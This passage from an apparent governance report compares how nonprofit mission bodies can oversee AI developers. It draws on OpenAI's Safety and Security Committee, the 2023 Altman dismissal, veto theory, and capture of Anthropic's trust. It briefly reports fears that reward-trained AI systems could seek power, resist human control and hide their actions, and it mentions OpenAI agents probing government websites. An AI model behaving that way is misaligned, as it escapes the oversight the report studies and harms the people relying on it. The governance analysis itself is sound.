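OpenAI has not published the legal definition of what the committee oversees. The board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution in September 2024, and the approval right is in the later contract, but outsiders have seen neither document. Not For Private Gain could not establish, for example, whether the SSC had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Kolter's broad description is reassuring, but if he and the company disagreed about whether something was a safety matter, what he could stop would depend on the wording of the contract that contains the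 approval right.

The members also have other work. Kolter runs a university department. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, still has his government job, where he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2025 the committee's other three members were also directors of OpenAI Group. If none of them has left the committee, they are a majority of its five members.

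Part-time members can oversee a complicated organisation if they have staff to do the detailed work, but the Foundation has no known staff for overseeing the company. In November 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

Suppose management sends the committee two hundred pages of test results a week before a launch. Its five busy members can read them, notice a gap and ask about it, and Kolter's testimony suggests that they do. They can't repeat the tests or search months of records for an incident that the report leaves out. Even a small technical team could do some of both. The Foundation could get such a team by using its right to have OpenAI Group provide staff free of charge.

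Employees can also warn the committee directly. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that staff who work on safety see risks first, and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them over their safety concerns. They dispute its account.

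Whoever is right about the dismissals, a committee without its own investigators depends heavily for information on employees willing to contradict their managers. It could protect them by giving staff a confidential way to reach its chair and requiring the company to consult the committee before dismissing a senior safety researcher.

Korbak and colleagues also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's September 2026 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could do much of the technical work that the committee's members have no time for, but they would need to report directly to the SSC, before the company removed anything confidential.

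### Why Paul Christiano joined

Christiano once led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In his statement on joining the board, he gave a rough personal estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, putting it at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He joined because he thought that OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", and that the committee needed expert help at a critical moment.

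Christiano is concerned about AI systems that can do AI research. He thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years before they can do all of it. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which could make the next improvement faster. Companies train these systems to earn as much reward as they can, and Christiano fears that this could lead the systems to seek power, resist human control and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had made the danger more than theoretical.

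Much of this could happen before a company released anything. An AI system that improves other AI systems inside OpenAI can be dangerous even if no customer uses it, as the Hugging Face incident showed on a smaller scale. So for the risk that worries Christiano most, the committee's oversight of development matters more than its power to halt a release. But Kolter's testimony describes only delays to models under review, and OpenAI has not disclosed any case where the committee stopped or changed a training run.

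Christiano wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the SSC that way. OpenAI has said it briefs the committee and that the committee oversaw the Hugging Face review, but what Kolter said in court is still the most detailed public account of the committee's decisions.

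Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee has delayed models or required safeguards, what resources it has, and how the company informed it of the incidents before the Hugging Face break-in. Some of this may have to stay confidential, because describing a model's weakness could help someone exploit it. OpenAI could still publish the number of delays each year, how long each lasted, and whether the committee or management asked for it.

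## What did the 2023 OpenAI crisis show about each form?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. No other mission body has publicly dismissed the head of a leading AI developer, so the episode is the best available evidence on full appointment control. For the other three forms, this section can only use the facts of the episode in a thought experiment.

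### The structure from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, so it created a for-profit company in which investors and employees could hold stakes. Their returns were capped, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees all signed agreements that the mission came first, even if that cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when the mission might conflict with investors' interests.

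Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, describe how the nonprofit's board controlled the business. The nonprofit owned a small company that acted as general partner of the partnership holding the investors' and employees' stakes. That company also managed another subsidiary, in which Microsoft owned a minority stake. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

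Microsoft invested $13 billion over five years and had no seat on the board. Not for Private Gain cites 2023 reporting that the nonprofit held only about 2% of the equity. The nonprofit's power came entirely from its legal position at the top of the corporate structure.

Only the nonprofit's directors appointed its directors. *Non-profit motives*, an article in *The Economist*, reports that a majority of them could add or remove members. The mission body and the board were therefore the same six people. Three of them, the co-founders Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

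According to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the board had an independent majority. By November, independent directors held only half the seats.

### Why the directors acted

Sutskever, the chief scientist, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, the transcript of his sworn testimony of October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The board reached that point after several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons. The nonprofit had always had formal control over its chief executive, but it could use that control only after a series of departures that nobody had planned for the purpose.

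After talking to Sutskever, the independent directors asked him for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo in a self-deleting email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the discussions "disappear".

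Altman and Toner were also in conflict by then. In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's. According to Toner, Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board, while the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss him (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and testified that he had at one point supported removing her.

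The independent directors' main complaint was that they could not find out what the company was doing. Toner testified in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal). McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and that the directors "had real doubts" about what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman rejected these descriptions and told the jury that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026).

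### From 16 to 22 November

On Thursday 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Their four votes out of six were the smallest possible majority.

The board announced the decision on Friday in a statement published by OpenAI (2023). It said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had hindered their work, but gave no examples. The directors also took Brockman off the board but expected him to stay on as an executive. He left the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three others also left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

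Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning. He testified that the directors would not clearly explain their reasons to him, and called the affair "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The American Bazaar reports from the same testimony that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire Altman, Brockman and much of the staff.

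Over the weekend OpenAI told its employees that the dismissal was a response to a "breakdown in communications" (Fortune, 2023), not to malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Employees still had no example of what Altman had done. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever did not know which side had proposed it. He was very unhappy about the idea but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

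On Sunday 19 November the board publicly stood by its decision and replaced Murati, who was by then trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. he asked how things were going, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing.

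By Monday 20 November Nadella had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. That day the vast majority of the staff signed a letter threatening to move there unless the board resigned (The Economist, *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*). More than 750 eventually signed. Murati was the first. Sutskever also signed, three days after he and the other directors announced Altman's dismissal, and later testified that he had wanted to save the company from destruction. On Monday evening Nadella said that OpenAI's governance would have to change and that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*).

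Many of the signatories had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if most of the staff left.

On Tuesday 21 November, California time, the board agreed to take Altman and Brockman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo was the only one of the previous week's six directors to stay on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside review.

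Microsoft had some influence over the choice of new directors. GeekWire reports that Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to Law360's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*.

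### Was the structure at fault, or the way the board used it?

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, argue that the structure failed. They call the directors of such a body "guardians", who answer to nobody and can override investors. In addition to the usual worry that guardians will do too little, they think guardians may do too much. They argue that OpenAI's directors caused "double trouble" by endangering investors while setting back their own mission. The company nearly collapsed, Altman returned, and the researchers who apparently cared most about safety eventually left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

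The danger to investors was real but brief, and by May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion. The claim about the mission is harder to accept as it stands. The safety researchers left after the directors had lost, and might have left sooner if nobody had challenged Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the replacement directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had resigned. This loss of experience resulted from the failure to remove a chief executive, so it does not show whether removing him would have served the mission.

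Aprill and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. In their view, if the directors could no longer supervise Altman well enough to know whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purposes, they were doing their duty by dismissing him. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, similarly told the jury that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a board's most important jobs, and that a board may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission.

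On this view, the power was sound but the directors used it badly. The law firm WilmerHale's review for the new board supports this view. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the directors acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The directors moved quickly, without notifying important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond.

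Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His deposition also shows how little he checked the memo's claims. He had heard from Murati, who had heard from a colleague, that the start-up investor Y Combinator had once pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He did not ask the colleague about this, and he did not speak to several other people the memo named as witnesses because it "didn't occur" to him.

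The directors had a reason for secrecy, since a chief executive who learns of an inquiry can rally his allies before it ends. But they could have prepared much more without telling Altman. They needed a few documented examples to show to staff, a call to Nadella shortly before the announcement, and above all a successor who would defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal, and failed to see that her own support would have done so. Murati wanted to know "which way the wind would blow", Toner said, and had not noticed that "she was the wind". By her account, then, the plan depended on someone whose support the board had not secured.

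After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, WilmerHale found that the directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Toner's testimony is consistent with that finding. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, with no single cause. OpenAI published only a summary of the review (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how the firm treated contrary evidence.

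Murati testified that Altman had lied to her about the safety standards for a new model (Peters 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The dispute was over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Sutskever's memo made a similar accusation, but he admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Schizer said that if Altman had skipped a review and misled people about it, a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe.

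WilmerHale is probably right that no dangerous product set off the dismissal. But part-time directors can oversee safety only if executives tell them the truth, so for a mission body a dispute about candour is partly a dispute about safety. The directors did not make that argument clearly in public during the week when it could have helped them.

### Formal and real authority

In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) quotes this alongside the philosopher Toby Ord's comment, "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." Both statements were true in a sense, because Altman was describing formal authority, the right to decide, and Ord was describing real authority, effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*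 (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this distinction.

In their model, a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as a chief executive, each try to learn which of several projects is best. Some projects are so bad that picking one blindly is worse than doing nothing. The principal learns enough to choose with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. The principal picks the project if she learns enough. If only the agent does, which happens with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, she approves his proposal as long as their interests overlap enough. In those cases the agent has real authority, although the principal could overrule him.

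Suppose a board learns enough to choose a project in 20% of cases, and its chief executive does in 90%. The board then makes the real decision in 20% of cases and the chief executive in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In the other 8%, nothing happens. If the chief executive's favourite project is also the best one for the mission 80% of the time, the mission gets its best project in 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.8, or about 78%, of cases. If the two match only 30% of the time, that falls to about 42%. A board that begins to doubt its chief executive can try to learn more or find someone whose aims are closer to its own. OpenAI's directors did not believe they could learn more from Altman, and chose to replace him.

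This explains the months before the dismissal better than the days after it. By 17 November the directors had decided and had the votes, but they had no way to make people keep working under a different chief executive. Aghion and Tirole's basic model has no agent who can leave and take the rest of the organisation along, and at OpenAI almost everything the board controlled could leave. The researchers could resign, Microsoft supplied the computing power, and new money depended on investors who expected a working company.

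The staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. That offer also changed what would happen if the directors refused to take Altman back. After his dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. She could be right in some circumstances, since a nonprofit devoted to safe AI might do better to close a dangerous company than to run it. But closing OpenAI would not have ended the work, because the same people would have resumed it at Microsoft, under no mission body. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella testified, referring to Microsoft's position if OpenAI imploded.

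Campbell signed the staff letter because she thought Microsoft would be even less devoted to safety and that Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI together, according to an account of her testimony carried by Sarkari Forms. Aprill and colleagues suspect that the letter would have meant more if its signatories had not stood to profit from the company's valuation. Both motives probably influenced the staff who signed, so the 750 signatures are weak evidence of how many employees thought Altman had been honest.

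The directors may also have had more bargaining power than they realised. Microsoft depended heavily on OpenAI. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for each company, and had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams to OpenAI. Absorbing hundreds of people in a week while keeping customers' services running would have been difficult and expensive. Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left, because the board backed down first.

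The directors did achieve some results, though modest ones for a body that had complete legal control. Altman and Brockman lost their board seats, and the new board commissioned the outside review. It also adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers, and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) followed in 2024.

### The same facts under a phased majority

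No company with one of the other forms has faced a similar crisis, so the rest of this comparison is based on reasoning rather than evidence. The people and complaints stay the same, and only the mission body's powers change.

Under a phased majority, the result depends on how far the phasing has gone. The table treats the three independent directors as the mission body's appointees and assumes that everyone votes and that a simple majority decides.

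| Board | Mission directors | Votes needed | Could they dismiss the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's actual board | 3 of 6 | 4 | Only with Sutskever's vote, which they had |
| Phased majority, first stage | 1 of 5 | 3 | Only with two other votes |
| Phased majority, second stage | 2 of 5 | 3 | Only with one other vote |
| Phased majority, final stage | 3 of 5 | 3 | Yes, if all three agreed |

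Anthropic later set itself a four-year limit for phasing in a majority of mission directors. If OpenAI had started a four-year phase-in when it took its first investors in March 2019, its mission directors would have had a majority by March 2023. If it had started with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in early 2023, they would probably have held one seat in November and been unable to dismiss anyone. The same complaints about the chief executive could therefore have led to a dismissal or to a single dissenting vote, depending on when the company first needed outside money.

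In the early stages, an investor would probably have chosen one of the other directors. If Microsoft had had its own director on the board, it would have been less surprised and might have had less reason to side with Altman immediately. But that director might also have defended Altman or persuaded the board to hear his side first. The board would have been more likely either to dismiss him more slowly and with better documentation, or to keep him.

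A phased majority held by a separate trust, as at Anthropic, would have made a bigger difference after the vote. OpenAI's directors were the mission body, so when the staff forced them out, nobody remained to choose successors who shared their concerns. They had to negotiate the new board with Altman, whom they had dismissed, while Microsoft, the company's largest investor, commented on the candidates. If a trust had appointed the directors, they could have resigned and left the trust's right to appoint their successors intact. The staff and Microsoft would then have had to pressure the trustees, who do not run the company and need not settle the matter within days. A trust would not have stopped researchers from leaving, but the mission body might have kept its seats even after losing the argument over Altman.

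### The same facts under vetoes over named matters

If the mission body had held only two board seats and a list of vetoes, it could not have dismissed Altman. Few companies would agree to a veto over removing the chief executive, and such a veto would only have let the mission body block his dismissal. The November 2023 crisis would not have happened, but directors who had stopped believing what Altman told them could only have argued with the other directors or resigned.

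Some people concluded from the crisis that a nonprofit should have influence over the company's fate but not control. Parr recommends this, along with separate boards, in *You Can Separate a For-Profit Company From a Nonprofit*, written after the crisis. That arrangement would have spared OpenAI a dangerous week. Whether it would have been better for the mission depends on whether the directors were right about Altman, which the trial testimony does not settle.

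Vetoes might have helped a year earlier. If the company had needed the mission body's consent for each release, the directors would have heard about ChatGPT from the company before its launch in November 2022, with time to ask what testing it had done.

Whether a reserved veto would have covered OpenAI's launches depends on how the list of reserved matters defined a release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free research preview, using a model from a family that developers could already use. A veto over "the first release of a model above a set capability threshold" might well have missed it, because ChatGPT was new mostly in how easy it was to use and how many people tried it. GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of a model already on sale, could have raised the same question. If Murati's account of the deployment safety board is right, the company might also have told the mission body that its consent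 was unnecessary.

Even so, a missed notice would have been easier to explain to staff and investors than a pattern of behaviour, because the mission body could have shown them which clause was breached and by which launch. OpenAI's directors had a 52-page memo they did not want to publish and a phrase about candour that persuaded almost nobody.

### The same facts under a mission committee

An advisory committee would have changed little, because it could only have reported its worries about Altman's candour to a board whose independent members already shared them.

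A committee with binding approval over releases could have held back ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo until it had seen the test results. It would also have known from its own records whether GPT-4 Turbo had been submitted to it. Sutskever relied on second-hand information on that question, and the trial was still examining it in 2026. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a legal study that opens with the OpenAI affair, Fan and Nguyen discuss requiring AI start-ups to have a board committee on security and safety.

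Using such a power would also have been less likely to set off a revolt. Employees who would threaten to resign over the loss of a popular chief executive might only grumble about a three-week launch delay. The SSC's two formal delays since then have caused no public crisis, although nobody knows whether either was long enough to hurt.

But many of the directors' complaints had nothing to do with releasing a model. By Field's account, they were concerned, among other things, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". A committee could have blocked the release of one model and still had to rely on the same chief executive's word about the next.

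## Which form decides fastest?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman with a single vote in November 2023, but they had discussed it for weeks, and the decision lasted only four days. Whether that was fast depends on which step we time. A mission body has to learn of a problem, decide what to do, make the decision take effect and, if the decision was wrong, reverse it.

### The four intervals

How soon a mission body learns of a danger depends more on its information rights than on whether it holds a board majority or vetoes. Managers cannot pass on a danger they have not understood themselves, as happened before the Hugging Face break-in. A veto or binding approval right helps in one way, because the company must bring its proposal to the holder before acting. Directors chosen by the mission body may hear earlier, through board papers, or may not hear at all.

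A board can decide as soon as its directors meet. Delaware law also lets it act without a meeting, but only if every director agrees in writing. A foundation or trust that can only appoint directors needs longer if the directors disagree with it, because it must persuade or replace them before the board votes again. A veto holder or a committee with binding powers can decide for itself.

A veto takes effect at once, because the company has not yet done what it asked to do. A board's order to stop something already under way depends on managers to carry it out. A charter can make an act void from the start if the veto holder did not consent to it, as one company's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* does for its investors. That works well for a merger or an issue of shares, which exist only in law, but no court can undo what people have already done with a released model.

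Mistakes also vary in how long they take to reverse. If a mission body wrongly refuses a release, it can consent a week later, and the company loses a week's sales. If it wrongly consents, it may be unable to undo that unless the consent expires. Replacing directors is also hard to undo, because the old directors may not want to return and the new ones may not want to leave.

### Why an extra consent narrows what can change

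In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis classifies political systems by their veto players, the people or groups who must agree before the status quo can change. The changes that can pass are those that every veto player prefers to the status quo, so adding a veto player may reduce the set of possible changes but can never enlarge it.

Whether a change can pass depends on how far apart the parties' preferences are, as well as on how many parties must agree. Suppose a company reserves 10% of its computing power for safety research, and each party prefers shares closer to the one it wants. The board wants 20%, so it prefers anything between 10% and 30% to the present share. If the mission body must also agree and wants 30%, it prefers anything between 10% and 50%, so requiring its consent blocks nothing the board would accept. If a large investor that wants 12% must agree as well, only shares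 between 10% and 14% can pass. If the investor wanted 8% instead, it would accept only a cut, and no change could pass.

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries from 1981 to 1991. As the theory predicts, governments whose parties were further apart ideologically produced fewer significant laws.

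The theory only partly applies to companies. It predicts which changes can pass rather than how many days they take. Researchers can estimate a political party's position from its manifesto and votes, whereas directors mostly vote in private. Ganghof (2003) points out in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* that even in politics it is hard to identify the relevant veto players and establish what they want. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft had no legal veto over Altman's dismissal, so a chart of formal powers would have left out both.

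Scholars also disagree about whether more vetoes must make a system less adaptable. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* argues that parties who deal with each other repeatedly can both keep their commitments and adjust to shocks. That could apply to a committee and a management team that expect to review many models together, because the ongoing relationship gives both sides a reason not to drag out any one review.

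The theory is most useful for AI companies because it makes us identify the status quo. Before a release, the status quo is that the model stays inside the company, so each additional party that must consent makes the release harder to approve but no harder to stop. For a training run already under way, the status quo is that it continues. If a board, a trust and a committee all had to agree to stop the run, any one of them could keep it going.

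### Rules that limit delay

The closest business parallel is a joint venture in which two companies each own half and neither can act alone. Ankura's *Who's in Charge* examined 30 such agreements and found that most had only boilerplate terms for settling stalemates, although 80% had a basic rule for passing a dispute up to more senior people.

A deadline limits how long the company has to wait. The California Attorney General's memorandum with OpenAI shows how to draft one. The OpenAI Foundation must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to certain major changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission. The 21 days do not begin if the notice leaves out required information. The Attorney General gets time to review the change rather than a veto, but the same rule would suit a veto holder. The holder could abuse the rule by always asking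 for one more document, so the agreement might give the holder three days to list everything missing.

Whether the mission body's silence at the deadline counts as consent or refusal matters more than the deadline's length. If silence counts as consent, the veto is only a right to object in time, which is reasonable for routine updates to a model already on sale. For the first release of a much more capable model, silence should count as refusal, even though this lets a slow mission body delay a safe product.

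A casting vote ends a deadlock immediately. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn notes that it may also give one partner effective majority control, and suggests that the two sides take turns nominating the chair who holds the vote, or give it to an independent director. Taking turns would suit an AI company badly, since the treatment of a dangerous model would depend on which side's chair held the vote at the time. An independent director could decide each case on its merits, but the mission body would no longer have a veto, because the director could side against it.

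Escalation works in a joint venture partly because managers who disagree can refer the question to the two owners, who may have less pride invested in the quarrel. A foundation's board has nobody above it. It could agree to refer disputes to an outside expert, but Attwells, another law firm, warns that outsiders may not know the business well enough. An AI company could partly solve this by choosing a testing laboratory and giving it access to the models before any dispute begins. Attwells also suggests keeping the list of reserved matters short, which saves time but leaves more decisions to management.

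Emergency powers can strengthen a veto or nearly abolish it, depending on who holds them. The chair of a mission committee might be able to order a pause alone, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the full committee confirmed it. The decision could then take as little time as a telephone call. Managers will also want an emergency power, for example to release an urgent security fix without waiting for consent, but a company racing its competitors could describe many other releases as urgent. Sharma recommends recording who made any override decision, and why, before the release.

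Sharma also advises boards, before they approve a launch, to ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills and obligations to customers. This is good advice for mission bodies too, because if such a delay would cause a financial crisis, a veto holder will be under great pressure not to use the veto.

### Ten days before a release

Suppose testers discover on day 0 that a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company plans to release it on day 10, and the chief executive wants to add a filter and keep to the date. Assume that:

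- the board and the mission body hear of the discovery on day 3;
- every meeting of a board, trust or committee requires two days' notice;
- replacement directors are ready to serve immediately;
- the holder of a veto received the request for consent before day 0 and has until day 10 to answer;
- managers and staff obey whatever decision results.

| Form | Situation | Earliest stop |
|---|---|---|
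| Full appointment control | The directors want to stop the release | Day 5 |
| Full appointment control | The directors refuse, and the mission body replaces them | Day 9 |
| Phased majority, early stage | The mission directors are outnumbered | Day 5, but only if other directors join them |
| Phased majority, final stage | All the mission directors want to stop the release | Day 5 |
| Phased majority, final stage | One whose vote is essential refuses, and the trust replaces that director | Day 9 |
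| Minority seats with vetoes | The mission body has not yet answered the request | Day 5 |
| Minority seats with vetoes | The mission body consented before day 0 | Never, unless the discovery cancels its consent |
| Mission committee, binding powers | The committee orders a halt | Day 5 |
| Mission committee, advisory | The committee advises a halt and the board then agrees | Day 7 |

Replacing directors takes until day 9 because it needs three meetings. The board refuses on day 5, the mission body changes the directors on day 7, and the new board votes on day 9. If the mission body hears of the release on day *h* and each meeting requires *n* days' notice, a direct decision comes on day *h* + *n* and a decision by replacement directors on day *h* + 3*n*. With two days' notice, a mission body that can act directly can stop the release by day 10 if it hears by day 8, while one that has to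 replace directors must hear by day 4. The latter can save two days by calling its own meeting before it knows how the board will vote.

A mission body with full appointment control may be able to win with hardly any new directors. If nine directors vote five to four for release, the body can remove two of the five and win the next vote four to three. But Delaware's default rule requires five directors to be present on a nine-seat board, so the three remaining supporters of release could block a vote by staying away. The body could still reach five by appointing one director who opposes release. At Anthropic, the employee vote that may apply to one of the trust's seats could easily use up the remaining days.

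The assumption about replacements is generous. Few qualified people could join the board of an AI company within two days, read the test results and take responsibility for cancelling a launch. Without candidates already lined up, the search alone would take longer than the ten days.

The veto works worst if the mission body has already consented, because the body then has nothing left to refuse unless the discovery cancels its consent. A committee with only an approval right would have the same problem once it had finished its review. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is better placed because it can also halt a release. OpenAI (2025) described the committee as able to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, so it can order a delay without setting an end date.

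A real case similar to this example occurred in September 2026, when OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model within days or weeks, as Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). A large developer can evidently cancel a launch at short notice if its managers agree. We can't tell from this case how long the cancellation would have taken if they had refused.

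### A danger with no release date

If the testers find the same capability in a model that the company is still training, or that only its own engineers use, no launch date forces management to tell anyone, so the mission body may hear on day 3, on day 60 or never. Delay is also more dangerous. A halt on day 9 would have kept the first model from the public as well as a halt on day 5, but a model that can already attack networks from inside the company might do so on any of the four days in between.

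A veto over releases does not help here, because the company never asks for consent. A board majority can still order the company to stop, because its authority does not depend on a list of reserved matters. If it hears on day 3, it can give the order by day 5. Mission directors who are in the minority can only try to persuade the others.

The SSC falls between a veto holder and a board. Its authority covers model development, but the strongest measure listed in the California memorandum is halting a release, so OpenAI and the committee might disagree about whether the committee could stop a training run.

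OpenAI's written safety rules have a related gap. Not For Private Gain notes that the Preparedness Framework applies to models the company uses internally, while the newer Frontier Governance Framework largely covers those it deploys externally. Of the two, only the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law if the company breaches it.

Managers can act much faster than any of these bodies once they see a problem. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The incidents dated from the summer, so most of the delay came before the decision to pause. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

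A pause like this changes the default from continuing the run to keeping it stopped. If restarting is a reserved matter, a mission body can use its veto to keep a dangerous run stopped as easily as it can block the release of a dangerous model. That is another reason to let staff pause a run on their own but require the mission body's consent to restart it.

A veto or a binding committee is the fastest way to block a release, because it can act without first persuading the board. A board majority is faster at stopping work already under way and at ordering something new, provided its directors agree and know what is happening. A mission body that must replace directors before it can act is slow at both, so it has to do most of its work earlier, when it chooses the directors.

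## Which form is hardest to capture?

A mission body that works mainly by choosing directors can be no more independent than its members. A company can influence who those members are, give them personal incentives to go along with it, control what they learn, or change their powers. If the members neglect the mission, much depends on whether anyone can take them to court.

Capturing a mission body's members is different from removing their power. Captured members keep their legal rights but stop using them against the company, whereas independent members who lose their vote or veto can only complain. OpenAI's structure guards mainly against members losing their power, while Anthropic's does more to keep them independent.

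### Who chooses the members?

Anthropic chose the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees now choose their own successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. Morley and colleagues explain that the trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

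Consultation is much weaker than a veto, since the trustees may appoint someone the chief executive dislikes, but an executive seldom needs a veto. If there are three good candidates, the executive can usually rule one out by expressing mild doubt.

Small biases of this kind can add up. Suppose each new trustee has a one in five chance of deferring to management, independently of the others. Once all five seats have changed hands, the chance that at least three trustees are deferential is about 6%. If the company's advice raises each trustee's chance to two in five, the chance of a deferential majority is about 32%. The true figure would probably be higher, because deferential trustees vote on the next appointment. Four of the first five trustees had left within about three years, so a bias in appointments would soon affect who holds the seats.

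The trust's designers gave trustees one-year terms so that they would review one another often. Such a short term lets the trust quickly drop a lazy trustee, but also a difficult one. loops also infers from the charter that the trust is party to a voting agreement, still unpublished in early October 2026, and notes that this agreement might require the trust to choose directors in a certain way.

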